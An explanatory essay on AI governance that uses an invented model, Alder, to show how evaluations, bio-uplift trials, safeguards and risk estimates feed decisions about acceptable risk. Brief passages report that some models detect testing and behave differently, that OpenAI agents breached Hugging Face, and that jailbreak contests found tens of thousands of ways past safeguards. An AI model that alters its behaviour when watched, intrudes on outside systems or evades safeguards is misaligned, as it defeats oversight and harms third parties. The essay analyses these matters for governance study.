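# Acceptable Risk, Permission to Develop and Emergency Response: The AI Governance Questions That Need Social Science and Law

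## What technical safety research can tell a decision-maker

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and international agreements that guide how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable that exist. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models on vast amounts of text and other data. A single model can write software, answer questions about virology and run a computer on its user's behalf. Some of these skills could also contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone make biological weapons or by letting the model hack autonomously. Such skills are called dangerous capabilities.

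*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), from a project that governments set up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, is the broadest account of what researchers know about severe risks. It draws on more than 100 experts and on evidence from before December 2025, and makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues found the evidence uneven. Criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. On biological weapons, AI systems match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but nobody knows how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work still hinders attackers. The evidence is thinnest on loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not cause this, and reported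 that some experts think it implausible while others take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) said in July that several developers could no longer rule out a "high" level of biological misuse risk from their models, and that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years".

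### How developers turn tests into decisions

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or checking who its customers are. Developers link evaluations to safeguards through capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger a set response, usually stronger safeguards. A risk threshold, by contrast, is a limit on the likelihood of harm of a given severity. Twelve companies published or updated documents setting out capability thresholds in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

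Deployment, or putting a model to use, can be external or internal. In external deployment, the developer releases the model to others, either as a service it runs or as open weights, which are files that anyone can download and alter. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model, often as an agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a rule that applies only at release does not cover them. An agent can also affect people outside the company that developed it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

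### Testing an invented model

Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model called Alder. Alder is invented, but its case combines things that have happened to real models.

The developer begins by working out who might misuse Alder and how. Making a biological weapon takes many steps, and testers cannot try them all. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic study might break national security law or the treaties that ban such weapons, and that its results could be dangerous to publish. Testers therefore use harmless stand-ins. Alder's testers choose one part of the work, growing and checking a harmless virus, and find that novices with Alder get further than novices without it.

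How much a test result means depends on the kind of test. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. On one benchmark about troubleshooting virology experiments, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts who took it. But a benchmark measures the model alone, and the worry is about a person using the model. Researchers therefore also run uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with similar people who have only the internet.

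Two uplift studies from February 2026 found that AI helped novices greatly with biology problems at a computer but gave no clear benefit in a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to AI or internet only and had them work in a laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both studies used models of the same generation.

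The laboratory result is too imprecise to show that AI gave no uplift. So few people finished in either group that the data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more finishers, and calculated afterwards that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial counts only against a very large effect on novices from the models of mid-2025.

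Specialists also disagree about why the novices failed. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up only by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 give correct advice more often, so the novices' failure may now be somewhat less reassuring. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' data give this argument some support, since 55% of the internet-only novices kept cells alive and growing, a task that people had expected to depend on hands-on teaching. But very few completed the whole sequence, which suggests that tacit knowledge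 is still a barrier for the harder steps.

A reassuring test result is also limited because, as Casper and Mindermann point out, the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A more skilled user might elicit worse behaviour, as might one who connects the model to other software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes cases where such additions made a system more capable than the bare model. OpenAI has begun testing for something like this. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes an evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own, with no novice involved. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and then behave differently.

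The positive result shows that Alder can help, at least with this task and these people, whereas a negative result would have shown much less.

Whether Alder has crossed a capability threshold depends on how the threshold is defined. For example, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) requires "material uplift", meaning an increase in what an attacker can do beyond what other public tools allow, in scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. Tests on one step of a harmless task cannot show that directly. In practice, developers have acted while still uncertain. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stronger protections without definitive evidence that it had reached the relevant threshold, because the company could not rule out that further testing would find it. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5's reasoning version,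 as Alder's developer does with Alder.

### Adding safeguards

The developer now trains Alder to refuse dangerous requests. It also adds classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. It assigns staff to watch for suspicious accounts, then asks outsiders to test the result.

Such testing can lead a developer to fix a weakness before release. In autumn 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's new flagship model in several configurations, including one with no biological safeguards, for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, although earlier models had refused them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set. The versions with full safeguards had refused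 throughout, so the weakness was in the model's own refusals, the second line of defence. The testing and the fix took less than three weeks, and OpenAI released the model to the public four days after the final report.

Outside testers can find a specific weakness and get it fixed, but they cannot certify that there are no others. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the protections of 19 AI systems in public use. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of novices reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

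Safeguards also change after launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes giving models the same 542 biology prompts at regular intervals. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions jumped from about 37% to 57%. The change made the model more useful and did not necessarily make it less safe, but a launch-day test would not have predicted it.

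Monitoring accounts catches some of the misuse that refusals miss. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A company can count the people it blocks, but the next step requires the number it failed to notice, which it doesn't have. If Alder's weights became public, monitoring would no longer work and users could remove much of the remaining protection.

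### Estimating what risk remains

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A simple version of the estimate for Alder multiplies four quantities:

extra successful attacks per year = *A* × *s* × (*u* − 1) × *f*

Here *A* is the number of serious attempts each year by people who would turn to Alder, and *s* is the chance that such an attempt succeeds without Alder. *u* is the factor by which Alder multiplies that chance, and *f* is the share of these people who get Alder's help despite the safeguards.

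One made-up but not absurd set of values is five attempts a year, a 1% chance of success, a 1.4-fold uplift like the one in Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate, and one attacker in ten getting past the safeguards. This gives 0.002 extra attacks a year, or one in 500 years. A more pessimistic set, with 20 attempts, a 5% chance, a 2.6-fold uplift and half the attackers getting through, gives 0.8 a year.

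The two estimates differ by a factor of 400. The uplift term, which a laboratory trial measures, accounts for a factor of four. Another factor of five comes from the safeguards, where testing helps somewhat. The remaining factor of 20 comes from how many people would try and how often they would succeed without Alder's help, and testing Alder gives no information about either. The calculation also assumes that uplift on one laboratory task carries over to a whole attack, and it leaves out how many people an attack would kill.

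Developers fill such gaps with expert judgement, which has a mixed record here. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about the laboratory trial before they knew its results. They included 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report that respondents to their companion survey predicted that 12% of novices would finish with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The true figures were about half the first forecast and a fifth of the second. This error was on the side of caution, but future forecasts could underestimate the risk.

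Some developers ask an easier question about marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as models already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial that compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing model, by having novices write plans for reconstructing a virus. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but the trial can't support that conclusion because, with so few participants, it could easily have missed a real effect.

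Nobody outside an AI company has to agree with its risk estimate. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

### What researchers agree on

Better science would narrow some of these ranges, and there is wide agreement about what to study. On 18 and 19 May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore for the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. They came from AI companies, government safety institutes, universities and civil society. The organisers had circulated a draft based on the *International AI Safety Report* and other research agendas, and they revised it over several rounds of comments. The result, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, appeared in July, with Casper and Mindermann among its lead writers.

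It sorts technical research into four areas. Risk assessment covers tests and uplift studies like those on Alder. Development covers building systems that behave as specified, and control covers monitoring them and intervening once they are running. Societal resilience, which includes incident response and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, became a separate heading only in 2026, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was falling short.

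The agreement covers research priorities but not the size of the risks, and Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that contributors differ even on how to rank the priorities. They also place AI policy research out of scope. That boundary is hard to keep, since one of the technical priorities is to develop practical thresholds for when a model's capabilities pose "unacceptable levels of risks". Researchers can work out how to measure whether Alder has passed such a threshold, but more uplift studies will not settle where to set it, because that depends on how much risk people are willing to bear and for what benefit.

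The document concludes that technical solutions alone "will be far from sufficient" and need robust policies alongside them. Its reason is that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives were too weak to make companies act.

Alder's developer has a test result, a set of safeguards and an estimate that ranges from one extra attack in 500 years to nearly one a year. Somebody must still decide whether that risk is acceptable, given Alder's potential benefits in medicine and elsewhere. The company also wants to train a more capable successor, but it is unsettled whether it needs permission and, if so, whose. If Alder contributes to an attack or its weights leak, someone will need the authority to stop it and a way to warn other governments, some of which will have had no say in its release.

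## The questions that measurement leaves open

More testing of Alder could show its developer how often the classifiers miss a dangerous request. The developer also needs facts about people and institutions that testing can't provide, such as how many people want to make a biological weapon and whether companies cut their tests short when a rival is about to release. Whether the developer must report a leak is a legal question, and the answer varies by country. Whether a benefit to patients can justify a risk to everyone else is a normative question, meaning one about what ought to be done.

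Each of these four kinds of question calls for different evidence, and often for different experts. Many practical questions mix the kinds:

| Question | Kind | What would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How often do Alder's classifiers miss a dangerous request? | System | Attempts by skilled testers to get past them |
| How many people a year would try to make a biological weapon? | People and institutions | Police and intelligence records, histories of past attempts |
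| Would a duty to report near misses make companies stop looking for them? | People and institutions | Experience in industries that already have such a duty |
| Must the developer tell a government if Alder's weights leak? | Law | Statutes, regulations and court decisions in each country |
| Can benefits to patients justify a risk to people who get none? | Normative | Moral argument, informed by what those people think |
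| Does Alder give novices "material uplift"? | System; people and institutions; normative | A trial, plus a choice of how much help is material |
| Did the developer take reasonable care? | Law; people and institutions; normative | Case law, other companies' practice, a judgement of what is reasonable |
| Is Alder safe enough to release? | All four | All of the above |

Mixed questions cause trouble because people can mistake an answer to the factual part for an answer to the whole question. For instance, the framework that defines material uplift has a cut-off of 100 casualties. Somebody chose that figure over 10 or 1,000, and no experiment could have determined which one to use.

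The same thing can happen in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a sample argument that a new language model is "safe and acceptable" because it does at least as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. The paper warns that such reasoning depends on how well the tests cover real conditions and cannot guarantee future behaviour. Even if the tests were perfect, the argument would depend on the risk from ChatGPT and Gemini being acceptable, and the example gives no reason to think it is.

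### From an estimate to a decision

The general argument has three premises:

1. An evaluation yields an estimate, such as how much a model helps a novice.
2. A decision also needs a standard for how much risk is too much, and someone entitled to apply it.
3. Technical skill supplies neither the standard nor the entitlement.

It follows that evaluators cannot settle, by evaluating alone, whether the developer should release Alder.

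The first premise is, if anything, too generous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that capability tests measure what a model can do, whereas risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Aviation illustrates the second premise. Engineers estimate how often an aircraft system will fail, but the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit, which is that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. An engineer who thinks this limit is too strict may be right, but can't change it. AI developers, by contrast, mostly write their own thresholds and apply them to their own models.

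In support of the third premise, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger of the University of Edinburgh asked before the Bletchley summit which technical experts could judge whether a harm to you is "significant". Their essay, the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, also gives historical examples of a different problem, in which engineers got facts about people wrong. They designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around an average man's body, and women died in crashes at higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients. Broader testing could have caught these mistakes, but it could not have settled how much extra cost or weight in a car a given gain in safety was worth.

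Better measurement would settle some disagreements about AI risk, but people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether to release a model. The two estimates for Alder differ by a factor of 400, and many people would change their minds about release if they moved from one to the other. But even if everybody accepted new evidence that put the figure at one extra attack in 50 years, a patient waiting for a drug that Alder might help to discover could still disagree with someone in a country that will never get the drug.

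Ziosi and colleagues' work gives some evidence on how much of the disagreement is scientific. They reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning through to mitigation, using the stages that international standards already set out. They listed 39 open problems and sorted them into three types:

- **Lack of scientific or technical consensus (8 problems).** For example, nobody knows how to remove a dangerous skill from a trained model so that it stays removed.
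- **Conflict with established risk management (18 problems).** Older industries state limits as the likelihood and severity of harm, for example, while AI companies use capability thresholds.
- **Poor implementation (12 problems).** Here people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it well, as when a developer picks and pays its own outside assessor.

One of the 39 problems has no label. Seven of the 39 concern setting criteria for acceptable risk, judging risks against them and deciding on deployment, and Ziosi and colleagues attribute none of these seven to a lack of scientific consensus. This is modest evidence, because the labels are their own judgement and the list is not exhaustive. A conflict with established risk management can also need a technical fix. One of the 18 such conflicts is how to filter training data so that a model never learns dangerous skills.

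Deciding whether to bear a risk is a different job from understanding it, so technical experts shouldn't necessarily set the standard, even if only they understand the risk well. A surgeon knows the odds of an operation far better than the patient does, but the patient decides whether to accept them. The comparison is imperfect because millions of people would bear the risk from Alder, and they can't each decide separately.

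People's views have to be combined somehow, and social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to do that. But Curtis, Iyer and colleagues note in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* that formal methods cannot settle who has a say, how to measure preferences or how to combine them.

Experts have to help write the standard, but that doesn't mean they should also make the final decision. Without their help, a legislature might demand proof that a model carries no risk, which no test could provide.

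### How much evidence is enough

The argument so far depends on the assumption that evaluators can produce an estimate without making value judgements and leave those judgements to others. This fits a common ideal of value-free science, in which social and moral values may influence which topics scientists study but not how they assess the evidence (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023, *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*).

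The philosopher Richard Rudner attacked that ideal in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner compared a test for a lethal ingredient in a drug with a test for defects in a batch of belt buckles. We rightly demand more certainty about the drug, for moral reasons. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever explicitly asked themselves that.

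Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. A little algebra shows where the values come in. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that Alder gives attackers real help. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, which means clearing Alder when it is dangerous, and *F* the cost of a false alarm, which means restricting it when it is harmless. Someone who wants to keep the expected cost down should restrict Alder when

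*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The cut-off is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Testing Alder helps estimate *p*, but how bad each mistake would be is partly a value judgement. Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 makes sense if the company thought a miss was much worse than a false alarm.

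Ordinary statistics involve the same judgement, less visibly. By convention, researchers often accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none, but Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would have missed a doubling of the odds of success about 64% of the time. A trial like this guards much better against a false alarm than against a missed danger. The researchers may not have intended that balance, since it can result from convention and from how few novices finish. Douglas (2000) explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that, with any given test, researchers can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both takes a better test or more participants.

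Douglas also argued that scientists face inductive risk well before they accept a hypothesis, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. One of Douglas's examples is research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Over 14 years, three groups examined slides of liver tissue from the same exposed rats and reached different results, because they used different standards for what counted as a cancerous lesion. AI evaluators make similar judgments when they grade a half-correct laboratory protocol, or decide how many attempts and which software tools to give a model before concluding that it can't do a task. If they allow fewer attempts or tools than later users will have, they make false reassurance more likely.

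In Douglas's account, values may affect how much evidence to demand, but they never count as evidence. A company's hope that Alder is harmless is therefore no reason to believe that it is.

Scientists could try to avoid the problem by reporting only a probability, such as a *p* of 3%, and leaving officials to decide whether it is too high. Rudner anticipated this and answered that reporting a probability of 3% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, so the problem returns. His answer is not very convincing, since a scientist can give a range and say how uncertain it is. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Douglas replies more convincingly that the 3% already depends on choices about method and grading, and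 that officials can't revisit choices nobody has disclosed.

Inductive risk therefore seriously weakens the idea that experts first measure a risk neutrally and officials then decide what to do about it. Douglas's dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), describes this as the traditional picture of risk regulation and argues that the first step was not value-free in the case of dioxin. The conclusion about Alder still holds despite this objection, because if evaluators make value judgements inside their tests, it matters even more that knowing virology does not entitle them to make those judgements for everybody.

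A public body could set tolerable rates of misses and false alarms before a trial starts, and evaluators could publish how their results change under stricter or looser grading. These steps would not remove the value judgements, but they would let other people see and debate them.

### What researchers have asked, and of whom

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, gave an early and influential list of open questions and wrote that scholarly attention to the AI revolution "remains negligible". Dafoe separated AI safety, which studies how to build AI, from AI governance, which studies the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. The agenda has one cluster on technical possibilities, one on politics among companies, governments and publics, and one on "ideal governance", which asks what arrangements we would want. These clusters roughly match questions about systems, questions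 about people and institutions, and normative questions. Existing law has no cluster of its own. Dafoe was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme risks.

Curtis and colleagues wanted to reach a wider group with the agenda they published in 2024. "Sociotechnical" in its title means treating an AI system as part of a larger system that includes people and institutions. The agenda grew out of conversations, mostly at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley, between researchers who usually work separately. It contains 15 proposals on governance, understanding AI systems and improving their social effects. Curtis and colleagues dropped ideas that won little support or that nobody was available to discuss in depth, so the list partly reflects who took part.

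One proposal is to study liability, which is legal responsibility for harm. Researchers would ask what existing law covers, how regulators are likely to apply it and which new rules would hold companies to account. The first question is legal, the second is about institutions and the third is largely normative. A study that answered only one of them would not be much use to a legislator. Another proposal is to run experiments on public deliberation. Researchers would first work out what a good process should achieve and then test which processes achieve it.

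Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, believe that the world should build the ability to halt frontier AI development and eventually use it. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, starts from this answer to the biggest normative question and lists about 400 further questions under four scenarios: an international halt, a US government project to develop advanced AI first, light regulation like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. It is meant for US national security officials and AI governance researchers. Most of the questions are about means, such as how governments could monitor the specialised chips that AI needs and what a good emergency plan would contain. Someone who rejects a halt could still use many of the answers, since a government might want to monitor chips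 for other reasons.

Ziosi and colleagues name who should work on each of their 39 problems, but they propose no solutions. Developers' teams are listed for all but two problems: how to stop companies gaming the categories that regulators use, and how to keep outside assessment independent. The lists also include regulators, standards bodies, ethicists, safety engineers and, in places, affected members of the public. They never include legal scholars or economists, which is strange for problems such as how to create incentives for monitoring after release, or how to trade off competing objectives when the effects are uncertain. The 2026 Singapore Consensus does not fill this gap, because it leaves policy research out of scope.

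### Working side by side and working together

Adding an economist to the list would not be enough if the economist worked alone. In multidisciplinary work, researchers from each field answer part of a question with their own methods, and someone puts the answers in one document. In interdisciplinary work, researchers from different fields frame the question together and adjust their work in response to each other's findings.

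A multidisciplinary study of Alder might have chapters by a virologist on uplift, an economist on medical benefits and a lawyer on liability. In an interdisciplinary study, the economist's estimate of what a missed danger would cost could determine how many novices the virologist recruits. The lawyer could say which records a court would need, and the developer could start keeping them before release. Inductive risk is a good reason to prefer the interdisciplinary approach, because researchers have to make some value judgements before a test starts.

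It is hard to measure how much of this happens. The best data compare AI safety, which mostly studies failures and misuse of advanced systems, with the neighbouring field of AI ethics, which mostly studies bias, fairness and other present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 relevant papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship collaborations stayed within one field.

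Roytburg and Miller's further claim, that a small group of people connects the two fields, is much weaker. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, but when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Their keyword method also classed 51% of the authors in the network as mixed, so the headline number may overstate the divide.

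Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared AI ethics and safety research by topic instead of co-authorship. They took 1,770 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they collected 1,780 safety papers from an earlier dataset and from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They used software to compare the vocabulary of the two sets, then drew up detailed lists of risks and remedies for each field. One of them read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories. They did this once using only the categories of the paper's own field and once using the categories of both, which showed where a safety paper dealt with an "ethics" problem or the reverse.

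The two fields' topics overlapped more than one might expect from the co-authorship figures. Researchers in both worry about systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Their methods differed more. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, a practice Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost completely absent from safety research. The language of safety papers has become more like that of ethics papers over time, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

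In the study, a single reader made the final classifications from abstracts alone, and some of the difference may come from comparing conference papers with laboratory output. The sample did not include specialist law or philosophy venues. How often safety researchers work with economists, psychologists or lawyers matters more for a decision about Alder, but neither study shows this.

### Secrecy, money and time

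Even a willing team would struggle to get the data. Estimating how many people would misuse Alder takes criminologists as much as computer scientists, and some of the best evidence would be the developer's records of suspicious accounts, but companies publish little of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues report that some companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, release anonymised summaries of how people use their models, but that disclosure is limited overall. Even less is known about how companies decide to deploy models internally.

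Outside assessors can often see only a model's answers, which is not enough for a rigorous assessment. Deeper access could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model. Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that learned them could train its model to pass. Researchers have proposed secure computing environments and contracts that would protect both sides, but Ziosi and colleagues describe the problem as largely unexplored.

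Funding affects which questions get answered. In many early audits that developers called external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Such arrangements also favour fast, quantitative tests over slower studies of how people use a system. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, having a regulator assign assessors in rotation and a legal right to publish critical findings. It is unknown whether funding also keeps safety and ethics researchers apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh raise the possibility but did not study it.

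Studies of people are also slow. The novices in Hong and colleagues' study spent longer in the laboratory than SecureBio spent on all its pre-release testing of GPT-6.2 Astra. A study of how hospitals or criminals adapt to a new model would take even longer, and the developer might have replaced the model before the results came out.

But some of the work doesn't depend on any particular model. Researchers can study what existing law requires, or how much risk people will accept for a given benefit, before Alder's successor exists and without its developer's permission.

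## Acceptable risk

A risk is acceptable when a decision-maker is justified in choosing the option that carries it, given the alternatives and the benefits. An operation that kills one patient in 50 can be an acceptable risk for someone who would otherwise die within months, but not for someone having a harmless mole removed.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, and marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline. Unlike acceptable risk, both terms describe only how much risk there is, not whether anyone should bear it. A negligible risk is too small to be worth anyone's attention, but a risk can be acceptable without being negligible. For example, a dying patient may be right to accept an operation with a 2% risk of death.

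A tolerable risk is one that people put up with to gain a benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it and will keep looking for ways to reduce it. The term became established through British nuclear regulation. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, first published guidance on tolerable risk on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

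HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out a broader framework with three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow them. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", meaning people treat them as trivial in daily life. Tolerable risks lie in between. If releasing Alder was the right choice, its risk could therefore be acceptable in the sense used here, even if it was too high for HSE to call broadly acceptable.

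### Choosing between options

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that, strictly speaking, people accept options, not risks. Every option combines costs, benefits and risks, so someone may choose an option for its benefits while disliking its risk. They concluded that no single number can express how much risk is acceptable, because the answer depends on the alternatives.

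Suppose Alder's developer can either release the model to everyone, which would cause 0.002 extra attacks a year, or withhold it. If the medical benefits are large enough, general release may be justified. Then an engineer finds a way to offer Alder only to verified hospitals and laboratories, which keeps nine-tenths of the benefit and cuts the risk to 0.0002. General release is now much harder to justify, although its risk hasn't changed. A risk limit of 0.001 would have forbidden general release even when it was the best option, and a limit of 0.01 would still permit it after a better option appeared.

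HSE's own practice supports the argument. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain, which is below the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. HSE took enforcement action anyway, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants at greater risk. HSE also accepts that emergency services may take risks that would normally be intolerable, for short periods, while saving lives.

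But I think the argument shows only that a limit can't define acceptable risk, and limits are useful for other reasons.

A limit can protect people who would otherwise be treated unfairly. HSE's top region is based on the idea that everyone has a right to some minimum of protection, however much others would gain. A limit also guards against a developer making almost any risk look acceptable by considering only one alternative, which is letting a careless rival release first.

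### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each way an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically, not to crashes as a whole. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's certification guidance, serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year could meet the limit for all 100 failures and still average one such accident a year.

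*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the UK's nuclear limits as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant-year. However, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), applies these figures to one person's annual risk of dying because of accidents at a site. The person is hypothetical and lives where the risk is highest, and the risk is the total from all the accidents that could happen at the site. The difference between the two units matters when several facilities share a site. ONR calculates that a single facility that only just met its separate targets for radiation doses would expose a neighbour to a risk of about 1 in 100,000, which leaves room under the 1 in 10,000 limit for the risk from other facilities.

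ONR considers a risk above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable. A draft revision, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), would change the lower figure from a "basic safety objective" to a "regulatory focus level", below which inspectors should not ask for further improvements. ONR (2026) explained in its consultation document that the figure is not a target for operators. The draft keeps both figures for fatal accidents and applies them to workers as well as neighbours, but raises several of the lower levels for radiation doses at least fivefold.

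These numbers are policy choices, and the British government is reconsidering how regulators use them. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define a national standard for tolerable risk. The government promised, in a statement to the UK Parliament, an independent expert panel on how to interpret the framework. ONR plans to update its own version once the panel reports.

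The upper limits also matter less than one might expect. HSE uses the same limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public and allows 1 in 1,000 for workers, but writes that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, which is about one-twentieth of the limit for workers.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Most of the pressure to improve safety in Britain comes from a different rule, which is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Its legal basis is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In symbols, a company must adopt a measure unless

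*C* > *D* × *V* × *n*

where *C* is the cost, *n* is the expected number of deaths avoided and *V* is the value placed on avoiding one. *D* is a factor greater than one that tilts the balance towards safety.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people. A new valve costing £100,000 would halve that chance for 20 years. It would avoid 50 × 1/20,000 × 20 = 0.05 deaths on average, worth £50,000 at the £1 million per death that HSE used in 2001. Because the valve costs twice its benefit, the company could refuse to buy it under a simple cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the company must buy it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which is a matter of judgement. HSE's guidance for major-hazard sites, *COMAH Safety Reports*, adds that this judgement should reflect the possibility of many people dying at once, which strengthens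 the case for the valve.

Companies rarely need to do this calculation. HSE expects them to start with established good practice, whatever the estimated risk, and finds that this is usually enough. AI developers have much less of it to draw on. Some cases are still easy, such as the weakness that SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The fix was quick, and ALARP would have required it even without an estimate of the probability of an attack.

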